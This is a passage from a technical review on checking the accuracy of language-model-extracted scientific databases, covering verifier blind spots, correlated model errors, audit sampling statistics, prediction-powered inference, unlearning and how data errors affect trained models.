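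The rules helped mostly by preventing false rejections. Without them, a verifier might reject an abbreviated journal name or a different notation for humidity. Two of the ten models gained nothing because they already accepted nearly all equivalent values. They erred by also accepting wrong values, and a list of permitted equivalents couldn't make them stricter. Yao and colleagues plan to add explicit rules against false acceptance, so this may be a limit of their current rules rather than of written rules in general.

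Leniency is the more serious fault for silent errors, but overall agreement hardly measures it. The comparison included about 4,620 pairs of equivalent values and 548 pairs that differed, so a verifier that accepted every pair would agree with the standard on 89% of them and catch no errors.

GPT-5 mini and o3 judged the full VerifiedLab database, and GPT-5 mini had also extracted the records. Their accuracy estimates differed by less than one percentage point in every category of field, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 mini may favour its own output, and recommend that people audit a sample of the released records.

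### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors a verifier misses by planting some and counting how many it reports. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, using data from a review of health objectives in urban planning. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare a table of information from ten documents with the documents themselves.

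| Planted error | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date for all ten documents | Approved nine, reported one |
| Wrong type of policy objective for seven documents | Approved all seven |
| Contents of two columns swapped | Missed the swap |
| Contents of rows swapped between documents | Missed the swap |
| Random sentences inserted in four cells | Approved three, reported one |

The model found two of 39 errors, by the team's count. The swapped rows and columns put wrong content in 40 cells, and the model approved all 40, citing page numbers as evidence. It also cited page numbers for two of the random sentences, which were not in the documents. A reviewer who saw only this feedback would have had good reason to trust it.

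The test was small, and its design probably hurt the result. The researchers ran it in autumn 2024 with one model, five documents at a time, and a deliberately simple prompt. The result is less useful as evidence of what current models can do than as evidence that a verifier can appear thorough without comparing the data with the source.

Newer models do much better on a narrower task. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations, of which 504 were correct. Each model received a sentence that cited a paper, along with the relevant passage from that paper. People had deliberately written most of the errors by changing a number, a name or the scope of a claim.

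When Liu and colleagues reduced the models' answers to "correct" or "incorrect", 93.8% to 98.0% were right. This is hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.78 to 0.86 they report for the "correct" category, which shouldn't change when the error categories are combined. Those scores would mean that roughly 80% to 90% of the decisions were right. Even about 80% is far better than finding two errors out of 39, but these models didn't have to find the relevant passage themselves.

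Nearly half of the incorrect citations had no support at all in the passage, and the models identified those almost perfectly. They had much more trouble with claims that were slightly too broad or too narrow. Letting the models reason before answering helped them name the type of error, but improved their judgments of whether a citation was correct by only 1.4 points on average.

In their reasoning, the models tended to correct a wrong name or a garbled technical term and then judge the corrected version. A verifier that does this can approve a database record that still contains the wrong name.

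### Agreement between repeated extractions

A pipeline can also extract the same value several times and keep it only if the answers agree. This takes more computation than a single check, because each repetition requires reading the paper again.

*A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (Jacobson, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called Elhuyar. In a pilot on radiation damage in tungsten, GPT-4o mini read each paper ten times, and the system dropped any data point that appeared in fewer than three runs. Under its normal procedure, people check data points that appear in three to five runs, and those that appear in six or more can often pass without review.

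The pilot began with 64 papers and ended with 14 data points from five of them. People checked all 14 and found them correct. This is a good result for precision, but the sample is small, and the researchers did not count the correct values that the system had dropped.

Repeating a run filters out occasional mistakes much better than habitual ones. If a model makes the same mistake in 10% of its runs, independently each time, the mistake will appear in at least three of ten runs only about 7% of the time. A mistake made in 60% of runs will appear in six or more of the ten, enough to pass without review, about 63% of the time. A mistake that appears in every run, as some did in the troponin experiment by Romanov and colleagues, gets a perfect score.

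Using different models should help, because they don't all have the same tendencies. How much it helps depends on how often they fail on the same items.

### When verifiers share their mistakes

Suppose two verifiers check 1,000 wrong records, and each catches 80% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss about 40 records (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000). If they miss exactly the same records, both miss 200, and the second verifier adds nothing.

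If two verifiers each miss a share p of the errors, the share that both miss is p² + φp(1 − p), where φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap.

| Correlation between the verifiers' misses | Wrong records that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (4%) |
| 0.39 | about 103 (10%) |
| 1 | 200 (20%) |

The middle value comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

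Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

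All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one whose errors were independent.

These items were more ambiguous than most database fields. People often disagree about them, and several models may share a reasonable reading that most people rejected. Models' errors may be less correlated when the task is to compare a number with a table. A vote among different models did better than repeated runs of one model on the brain-organoid questions from Romanov and colleagues.

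Models can also give the same wrong answer, so a pipeline that treats agreement as confirmation can accept errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

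Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A stronger verifier may therefore catch a larger share of errors than a weak one, but the errors it misses may be more like the generator's own. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially related ones, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

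*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) later found the same pattern across different kinds of judge. It compared language models with decision models, which score work against written criteria faster and more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more computation. The researchers could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions in the criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

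*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues for using a different source of evidence to check cases where the judges' vote is close. One earlier system did this by calling a program for formal logic whenever five models split three to two. Checking only close votes saves effort, but it misses errors on which all the models agree.

An equation or a unit rule also provides a different source of evidence, since its result doesn't depend on how a language model interprets a sentence, but it does depend on the values the generator extracted. Two of the unit errors in the Pockels audit escaped because the generator had also failed on the stiffness values that the equation needed to expose them.

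## Sampling audits and what to do when one fails

Automatic checks can miss the same errors the generator missed, so the number of records they pass doesn't show how many errors remain. To estimate that number, a team needs to draw an audit sample at random, with known selection probabilities, and have people compare its records with the sources. A few hundred records are enough to put an upper limit on the error rate in a dataset of a million, even though the auditors will never see most of the errors.

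### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share p of the items in a dataset is wrong. A random item is correct with probability 1 − p, so n random items are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If auditors find no errors, they can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean sample unlikely. By the usual convention, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If 1% of the items in a dataset have errors, 299 is the smallest random sample with less than a 5% chance of containing none of them. A team that checks 299 random items and finds no errors can therefore rule out an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

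| Error rate to rule out | Errors in a million items | Clean items needed, 95% confidence | Clean items needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If a sample of n items contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. This common shortcut is called the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* presents a formula that lets researchers choose the confidence level.

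The size of the dataset hardly affects how precisely a sample estimates the error rate, as long as the dataset is much larger than the sample. However, the same error rate means more errors in a larger dataset. If a dataset of a million items had 5,000 errors, a rate of 0.5%, a sample of 299 would still contain no errors about 22% of the time.

The rule also works only for a sample size fixed in advance. To rule out a 1% error rate, a team needs 473 items if it plans to tolerate one error and 628 if it plans to tolerate two. A team that finds an error in its first 299 items can't draw another 299 and report only the second result.

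An audit of the finished dataset can find wrong items but not items that were wrongly left out, so people also have to sample what the pipeline rejected. Suppose a filter keeps one million of 100 million web pages. If a random sample of 299 rejected pages contains no wrongful rejections, auditors can conclude with 95% confidence that the filter wrongly rejected less than 1% of the 99 million pages it discarded. But that could still mean almost 990,000 good pages were lost, nearly as many as the total number of pages the filter kept.

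### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Requiring a perfect sample also means rejecting some datasets that have very few errors. A sample of 299 items from a dataset with a 0.1% error rate would contain at least one error about 26% of the time. Engineers in the Bell telephone system faced this problem with manufactured parts, and their solution, acceptance sampling, also applies to batches of records.

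In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) start with the tolerance, which is the lowest defect rate that the buyer wants to keep out. They define the consumer's risk as the chance that a batch with this defect rate passes. In their example, a batch has 1,000 pieces, the tolerance is 5%, and the consumer's risk is 10%. The inspector checks 130 random pieces and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. Otherwise, the inspector checks all the remaining pieces. If batches normally contain 1% defective pieces, the inspector checks an average of 164 pieces per batch.

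Many combinations of sample size and permitted errors give the same protection. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compare several of them for batches of 1,000 that normally contain 0.45% defective pieces. Each combination below gives a batch with 3% defective pieces a 10% chance of passing.

| Pieces in the sample | Defects allowed | Chance that a normal batch passes | Average number checked per batch |
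|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 71.3% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 89.1% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 95.8% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 98.4% | 223 |
| 325 | 6 | over 99.9% | 325 |

The zero-defect plan has the smallest sample but requires the most work, because it sends 28.7% of normal batches to a full inspection. The 170-piece plan requires the least work. Dodge and Romig also describe double sampling, in which inspectors pass or fail a batch on the first sample if the result is very good or very bad, and take a second sample if it is in between.

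If inspectors correct every defect they find, the plan also limits the average error rate after inspection. Good batches start with few errors, and bad ones usually fail and get a full check, so this rate is highest for batches in between. For the 170-piece plan, it peaks at about 0.7%, when about 1.3% of incoming pieces are defective.

Three of the method's assumptions need checking when it is applied to records. Each batch should come from one process, meaning one version of the model and rules and one kind of source. If old scans and modern PDFs share a batch, the PDFs can lower the overall error rate enough for the batch to pass despite many errors in the scans. Dodge and Romig also assume that inspectors never overlook a defect and that they can check everything in a failed batch. Reading every paper behind 1,000 records may cost more than extracting the records again.

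Acceptance sampling leads to a decision about each batch. Dodge and Romig do not use the number of defects in a sample to estimate the batch's quality. A team that wants to publish an error rate has to design its sample for that purpose.

### Averages that hide the worst fields

This example uses a schema with 97 fields in three groups, like that of VerifiedLab, the solar-cell database from Yao and colleagues. The error rates are invented.

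| Group | Fields | Error rate | Expected errors per record | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple values | 24 | 1% | 0.24 | 3% |
| Conditions | 43 | 5% | 2.15 | 31% |
| Relational fields | 30 | 15% | 4.50 | 65% |
| All fields | 97 | 7.1% | 6.89 | 100% |

The average error rate is 6.89 / 97, or 7.1%. A team that accepts anything below 10% would release this database, including relational fields in which more than one value in seven is wrong. Those fields make up less than a third of the schema but contain about two-thirds of the errors.

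Real averages can hide even larger differences. In the comparison of model and human answers by Cinar and colleagues, the averages were 78% and 82%, but scores for individual fields ranged from 32.4% to 100%. The perfect score is uninformative too, because the reviewers had answered "yes" for all 536 papers in that field, so a program that always wrote "yes" would have scored the same.

A stratified audit draws a separate sample from each group, so that the team can read more of the fields it worries about. Suppose it checks 50 simple values, 100 conditions and 150 relational values. It should find about 28 errors in these 300 values, which is 9.3%. That overstates the rate for the database, because half of the sample comes from the worst group. The team has to weight each group's rate by the number of fields in it:

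(24 × 1% + 43 × 5% + 30 × 15%) / 97 = 7.1%

With 150 relational values, the 95% interval for that group's error rate is about 9% to 21%. The interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the group is worse than average. Ruling out a 1% error rate in every field separately would take 299 clean values for each of the 97 fields, or 29,003 checks.

### Many fields from few papers

Checking many fields from one paper takes less work than checking one field from each of many papers, because the reader has to understand a paper before checking any of its fields. The drawback is that errors within a paper tend to occur together, for example when a bad scan damages a whole table.

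Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if errors in the same paper are unrelated and 1 if a paper's fields are either all right or all wrong. If n fields come from papers with m fields each, they carry about as much information as this many independent fields:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Even a small correlation has a large effect when m is large. For 970 fields and ρ = 0.05:

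| How the team chooses 970 fields | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 97 fields from each of 10 papers | 970 / 5.8 ≈ 167 |
| 10 fields from each of 97 papers | 970 / 1.45 ≈ 669 |
| 1 field from each of 970 papers | 970 |

If all 970 fields were correct, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.3% on the error rate. With an effective sample of 167, the limit would be closer to 1.8%.

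Even that figure may be too optimistic for rare problems that affect whole papers. Suppose 5% of the papers are scans that the pipeline reads badly. A random sample of ten papers would contain none of them 60% of the time, and checking more fields in those ten papers would not help. A team can reduce this risk by sampling scans as a separate group.

The analysis also has to account for clustering. To calculate the uncertainty in their comparison of verifiers, Yao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 papers at random, with replacement, from their set of 100. They kept all 97 fields of each paper together, so the spread of the results reflects how much whole papers differ. Drawing individual fields would have treated the 9,700 decisions as independent and made the results look more certain than they were.

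### Finding errors and estimating their rate

A team that wants to remove errors should start with the most suspicious records. Manoj and colleagues divide each automatic check's score by the threshold at which that check flags a record, and use the largest result as the record's suspicion score. In their simulated literature, where 15% of the records were wrong, the most suspicious 10% of records contained 64% of all errors, and the top 15% contained 83%. Random reviews of the same sizes would have found 10% and 15% of the errors.

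A database of 10,000 such records would contain 1,500 errors. Reviewing the 1,000 top-ranked records would find about 960 of them, while a random sample of 1,000 would find about 150. But the ranked review reveals little about the overall error rate, because the rate is 96% in the reviewed records and 6% in the remaining 9,000. Manoj and colleagues could calculate the share they had found only because they had created the errors themselves. In a real database, a reviewer who found 960 errors wouldn't know whether 50 or 5,000 remained.

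The two kinds of review work well together. After correcting the top 1,000 records, the team can draw 300 at random from the other 9,000. If 18 of those are wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 9%, or about 300 to 800 errors remaining in the 9,000.

Wu, Peek and colleagues (2025), in *amc*, show how a random sample can reveal errors without giving an error rate. Their language-model tool labels astronomy papers by how they use a telescope, for example whether they report new results from its data or only mention it. They drew 100 entries at random from a human-labelled dataset, 25 for each of four telescope categories, and inspected the cases where the tool disagreed with the human label.

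Wu and colleagues list five entries with possible problems. One paper had two labels that should exclude each other. Another mentioned the James Webb Space Telescope under its earlier name but was labeled as not referring to the telescope. The other three lacked the main text, so nobody could have reached the recorded label from the data provided. Wu and colleagues describe the error rate across the dataset's 80,385 entries as unknown, because the dataset has no gold standard. The five entries don't establish a rate of 5%, because labels that the tool agreed with were not inspected and the four categories are not equally common.

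The audit of the Pockels pipeline has a similar limit. All 112 accepted values it covered came from three papers with curated values, so the 27% defect rate applies to those papers, not the whole database.

### Combining model labels with a few human ones

A model can check far more records than people can, but its error count is biased if it misses some errors or flags correct records. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-checked sample to measure and remove this bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the following estimate for an average:

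estimate = average model label in the large set − average of (model label − human label) in the small set

For an audit, a label is 1 if a record is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average label is the error rate. In an invented example, a verifier reads 100,000 records and marks 9% as wrong. Both the verifier and a person then check another 500 random records from the same database:

| | Person: wrong | Person: right |
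|---|---|---|
| Verifier: wrong | 35 | 5 |
| Verifier: right | 25 | 435 |

In this small sample, the verifier marked 40 records as wrong, or 8%, while the person found 60, or 12%. The verifier's rate was four percentage points too low. Adding those four points to its 9% rate in the large set gives an estimate of 13%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 9% | 8.8–9.2% |
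| Person alone | 12% | 9.2–14.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 13% | 10.9–15.1% |

The verifier's interval is the narrowest and probably excludes the true rate, because reading more records reduces random variation but not bias. The combined method is more precise than human labels alone because it only has to estimate how often the verifier and the person disagree, which here is on 30 of 500 records. An equally narrow interval from human labels alone would require about 900 labeled records.

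The number of labels saved depends on how accurate the model is. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method in seven applications, using data that already had true labels. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images with the method and 449 without it. For a question about gene expression, they needed 764 labels instead of 900. In all seven applications, treating the model's labels as correct gave an interval that missed the true value.

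*PPI++* (2023) notes that when the model's predictions are inaccurate, the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone. It therefore multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ, which can reduce or remove their influence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, so the weight affects only the estimate's precision.

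Auditors can also save effort by focusing human review on the records where models are least certain. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) chooses which models should label each record, based on their cost and accuracy, and asks for human labels more often where those models leave more uncertainty. It then weights the results so that records with a higher chance of selection count for less. Weighting can't correct a purely ranked review in the same way, because most records in such a review have no chance of selection.

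All these methods rely on human labels from a sample with known selection probabilities, and they treat those labels as correct.

### When the checker also makes mistakes

People checking a record can make the same mistakes as the generator, especially when a value appears in the source but belongs to another device or condition. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before interpreting a report of zero events. An audit that finds no errors should be questioned in the same way. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299 clean items if the checker catches every error, 373 if the checker catches 80% of them, and 598 if the checker catches half.

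When a checker does report errors, some may be false alarms. If the checker catches a share s of real errors and wrongly flags a share f of correct items, the reported rate is

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate gives

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

With s = 80% and f = 1%, the mistakes can push the result in either direction:

| Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
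| 2% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 24.1% |

When errors are rare, false alarms make the data look worse than they are. When errors are common, the missed ones matter more.

To measure s, a team can plant known errors in the audit sample without telling the checkers which items it altered. If the checkers find 40 of 50, the estimate for s is 80%, but with so few planted errors the true value could be from 66% to 90%. The team can estimate f by including items it knows are correct.

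The planted errors must resemble the errors the team fears. A checker who catches every misspelled unit may still approve a correct number recorded under the wrong experimental condition. If a verifier caught only two of 39 errors, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the test by Stewart-Evans and colleagues, its finding no errors in 299 items would rule out only error rates above about 20%.

A second method compares the errors found by two checkers who work independently on the same items. Suppose one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second checker found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If that checker also found two-thirds of all errors, the total is 50 / (2/3) = 75. Together they found 70 different errors, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

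The estimate is too low if both checkers tend to miss the same errors. Two verifiers that each catch 800 of 1,000 wrong records would both miss about 103 if their misses had the 0.39 correlation that Kohli measured. But their lists would overlap so much that the formula would estimate only about 14 missed errors. Pairing a person with an equation therefore gives a better estimate than pairing two similar models.

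Careful reviewers sometimes disagree about the right answer. Cinar and colleagues used reference data that took about a year to build, with two trained reviewers for every paper. The reviewers agreed 74% of the time on average, and a third person settled the other cases. An audit with a single reader would have hidden these disagreements, and the reported error rate would have depended partly on who the reader was.

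### After a failed audit

When a batch fails an audit, the team knows it has too many errors, but not where most of them are. If the batch is small, people can check all of it. Otherwise the team can discard it or extract it again. Running the same model with the same instructions will reproduce most systematic errors, so the team has to find out what went wrong before extracting the batch again.

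The corrected batch needs a new random sample, because the team has already seen the errors in the old one and may have fixed only those. Repeated audits also give a bad batch more chances to pass. If an unacceptable batch has a 10% chance of passing each audit, and three rounds of changes leave it just as bad, it has a 27% chance of passing at least one of the three follow-up audits.

Provenance helps the team find related errors. If an auditor discovers that the pipeline stored "5 kV/cm" as a temperature of 5 K, the team can search for every temperature whose source passage contains "kV/cm". It can also review other records from the same paper, conversion route, model version or rule version. One error may lead to hundreds more this way, but the team should leave these out of the estimated error rate because it didn't choose those records at random.

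Manoj and colleagues recommend one of five outcomes for each suspicious value:

- accept it if the flag has an explanation, such as an unusual measurement condition;
- repair it if the team has identified the error and verified the correction;
- hold it if the evidence doesn't settle the question;
- give it less weight in training if the team has to use it before a review;
- reject it if it breaks a firm physical rule.

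They always store the reason and never delete a value without a trace. In their simulation, automatic repair brought 92% of the values that looked wrong by a power of ten close to the truth. The other 8% had different errors that happened to look like a misplaced decimal point, so the repair replaced one wrong value with another.

If only some fields fail, the team can release the rest. Yao and colleagues publish a reliability score for each category of field, and propose using a field in automated analysis only if its category scores high enough. A category score can't show which values are wrong, and a high-scoring category may still contain an unreliable field. Their benchmark suggests that software could accept simple values, calibrated verifiers could check conditions, and experts could handle ordered layers, concentrations and stability tests. They have not yet tested this arrangement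 from start to finish.

Manoj and colleagues also call for numbered releases with a record of every change, so that users can retrain their models on the corrected version.

### Withdrawing a release

Sometimes a dataset's creators can't repair it. In 2006, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Software took tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, an English lexical database, and downloaded images that search engines returned for each one. Nobody removed the slurs from the list, so the software labeled pictures with them, including pictures of people.

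In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane drew attention to these labels, and the dataset's creators took it offline. The creators explained that the dataset was too large and its images too small for people to inspect reliably, so even a manual review could not guarantee that all offensive images would be removed. They asked other researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

Every entry was a valid image with a valid noun, so a format check would have passed them all. The collection was withdrawn more than a decade after it began, and withdrawing it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Two smaller datasets made from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, remained in wide use as benchmarks. Their creators had chosen their own categories and had people check the labels, so the offensive nouns did not carry over. Parts of a withdrawn dataset can thus remain in circulation,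 and users need to know the provenance of those parts to tell whether the reason for the withdrawal applies.

### Removing bad data from a trained model

Deleting a record doesn't change the models already trained on it. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the bad data, but this is expensive for a language model trained on trillions of tokens. Machine unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result at a lower cost.

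*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the data into separate parts, training a model on each part, and combining the models' predictions. If a record turns out to be bad, retraining only the model that used it removes the record's influence completely. But splitting the data can make the combined system less accurate, and because the method has to be in place before training starts, it doesn't help with a single large model that already exists.

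Other methods adjust a finished model to stop it giving certain answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether these methods remove the information or only suppress it. After applying unlearning to a set of facts, they retrained the model on some of those facts and asked about the others, which it could not have worked out from the ones it was given. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the information was still there. Later fine-tuning could therefore bring back an error the model learned from a wrong value in a dataset, even if unlearning seemed to have removed it.

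Unlearning also requires a list of what to remove. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) corrupted part of the training data for image classifiers and gave unlearning methods a list of only some of the corrupted examples. Most methods failed unless the list contained most of the corrupted data. Retraining from scratch without the listed examples also failed, because the new model learned the same faults from the corrupted examples that remained.

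Both tests date from 2024, and newer methods may remove listed data more thoroughly. For silent errors, an incomplete list is a harder problem than incomplete removal. If a team found 64% of the errors in a database, as in the ranked review of simulated records, and retrained its model without them, the new model would still learn from the other 36%.

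## What wrong data do to one trained model

A model trained on a database that still contains errors may predict almost as well as one trained on correct data, or it may put the errors at the top of its recommendations. The outcome depends on how many errors there are, how large they are, whether they follow a pattern, and how people use the model.

### How one value can outweigh thousands

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the recorded values. A common choice for numerical data is squared loss, the sum of the squared differences. In the simulated literature that Manoj and colleagues used to test their checks, the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of a property, so a value wrong by a factor of 1,000 is off by 3. Correct reports of the same material typically differ by about 10%, or 0.043 on this scale.

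- Loss from the wrong value: 3² = 9
- Loss from a correct value: 0.043² ≈ 0.00185
- Ratio: 9 / 0.00185 ≈ 4,900

One such error adds about as much loss as five thousand correct records. Its pull on the model during training depends on the difference, not its square, but is still about 70 times that of a correct record. A flexible model may memorise the wrong value, which also distorts its predictions for similar materials.

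Manoj and colleagues trained models on data in which 15% of the records were wrong, then compared the predictions for new materials with the true values.

| Training method | Mean absolute error (log scale) | Typical prediction is off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Data without errors | 0.132 | 1.36 |
| All records, squared loss | 0.175 | 1.50 |
| One median value per material | 0.171 | 1.48 |
| A loss that limits the pull of large errors | 0.153 | 1.42 |
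| Suspicious records count for less | 0.140 | 1.38 |
| Checks repair or remove suspicious records | 0.136 | 1.37 |

Taking the median hardly helped, because just over half of the materials had only one report. Changing the loss recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but almost none when 30% of the records were wrong. Cleaning recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but when the data had no wrong records, it removed correct ones and raised the model's error slightly, from 0.132 to 0.139.

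The real Pockels database gives a similar result. When the team skipped the step that compares values between papers, nearly all records had the same weight in training. The model's error was 37.3% lower than a baseline that always predicts the average, compared with 45.6% lower when the step was included. Both figures come from tests on the database's own records, some of which are probably wrong.

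### Errors in the test data

In the simulation, the true values are known, but a real team usually tests its model on records set aside from the same database, so the test data contain the same kinds of errors as the training data. Manoj and colleagues measured how much this distorts the results.

| Test data | Error without cleaning | Error with cleaning | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.175 | 0.136 | 22% |
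| Records with errors | 0.319 | 0.269 | 16% |

When recorded values in the test data are wrong, the test counts correct predictions as mistakes, so the cleaned model looks about half as accurate as it is and the gain from cleaning looks smaller. Results also varied three to five times as much between simulated databases, so a team with only one database could easily conclude that cleaning wasn't worthwhile. Checking a few hundred test records by hand before comparing models avoids much of this problem.

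### Searching for the best material

Errors in a materials database do the most damage when researchers search it for the material with the largest value of some property, which is often why they built it. Errors made up 39% of the twenty largest values when 5% of the simulated records were wrong, and 89% when 15% were wrong.

A tenfold error raises an ordinary value far above the correct ones, so a search for the maximum selects the inflated values. Training a model first doesn't solve this, because the model learns from those values and predicts high values for similar materials too. A laboratory could then spend months making samples that were never promising.

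Cleaning reduced the share of errors in the top twenty from 89% to 1%, although the checks caught only 81% of all errors. The largest errors are the easiest to detect, and the wrong records that remain mostly have ordinary values. But a material with a truly exceptional value also looks suspicious. When a search may turn up such materials, Manoj and colleagues therefore consider it safer to give suspicious records less weight than to remove them.

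Errors that make a value too small are harder to notice than errors that make it too large. If a pipeline stores a value ten times too small, as happened with four coefficients of potassium niobate, the material drops down the ranking and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

### Random and consistent errors in language models

A single extreme value has less effect on a language model. In pretraining, the model predicts each token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. A token with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 6.9 to the loss, while one with a probability of one in two adds about 0.7. A surprising wrong date therefore counts only about ten times as much as an ordinary word.

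This helps explain why random noise does little harm. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that 5% noise raised the loss by only 0.2%, and that training did not collapse even at 20%. Unlike random noise, false statements contain claims that a model can learn, so they can do more harm, especially when they agree with one another.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a planted error. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. After training, Krestnikov calculated what share of the probability went to the correct solution:

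share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The third row in the table is from a version where a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, so the model could learn to predict the error.

| Planted errors | 86 million parameters | 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
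|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Predictable from a digit in the problem | not tested | 43.1–44.7% |

Models gave correct solutions a modest advantage over random errors, but none over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. The scores in the second row are slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter. In the third row, the correct solution still had a higher probability than the specific wrong one in the training data, so the low scores may only mean that the models were less certain.

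The difference was larger when the models had to write solutions themselves. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained with errors that followed a consistent rule. Random errors split the probability among many wrong answers, so the correct one can still be the most likely.

A false rule gains a further advantage when the solutions that follow it outnumber the correct ones. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models assigned the false solution a higher probability in 90% of pairs. But when there were four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still received 36.1% of the probability, well above the 20% expected from its frequency.

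Krestnikov also withdrew some earlier conclusions. A common test compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer, and on that test the 86-million-parameter models were right 87.4% of the time with random errors. Much of that apparent preference for the truth arises because the probability of wrong answers is split among many forms. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference on the main dataset. One other false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, lost some probability to the correct answer, so consistency may not be the only thing that matters.

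These errors were deliberate, the models were small, and the error rate was much higher than in most real datasets. But the distinction between random errors and false rules also applies to accidental errors. Scanning mistakes are mostly random, while a unit convention misread in every paper acts like a false rule.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

An early study found that a fine-tuned model tolerated some errors in its training data and copied others exactly. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *DONKII*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on 6,985 instructions with answers. About 8% of these contained errors that people had made while building the dataset. The model scored 35.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 35.9 for a model trained on corrected data. It also correctly answered some instructions whose training answers had been wrong.

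The dataset used to train a model called T0 contained a mistake. One prompt template, for asking whether two questions had the same meaning, always came with an empty answer. When tested with that template, T0 always returned an empty answer. The mistake affected only a small part of the dataset, but that part included every example of the template.

A solution with a wrong final answer may also contain a lot of correct material. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on step-by-step solutions that a larger model had written, including solutions with a wrong final answer. In an arithmetic game called Countdown, the models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Training on wrong solutions raised accuracy to between 16% and 21%, compared with between 34% and 38% for correct solutions. The wrong solutions all followed the rules of the game, so they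 still taught useful steps.

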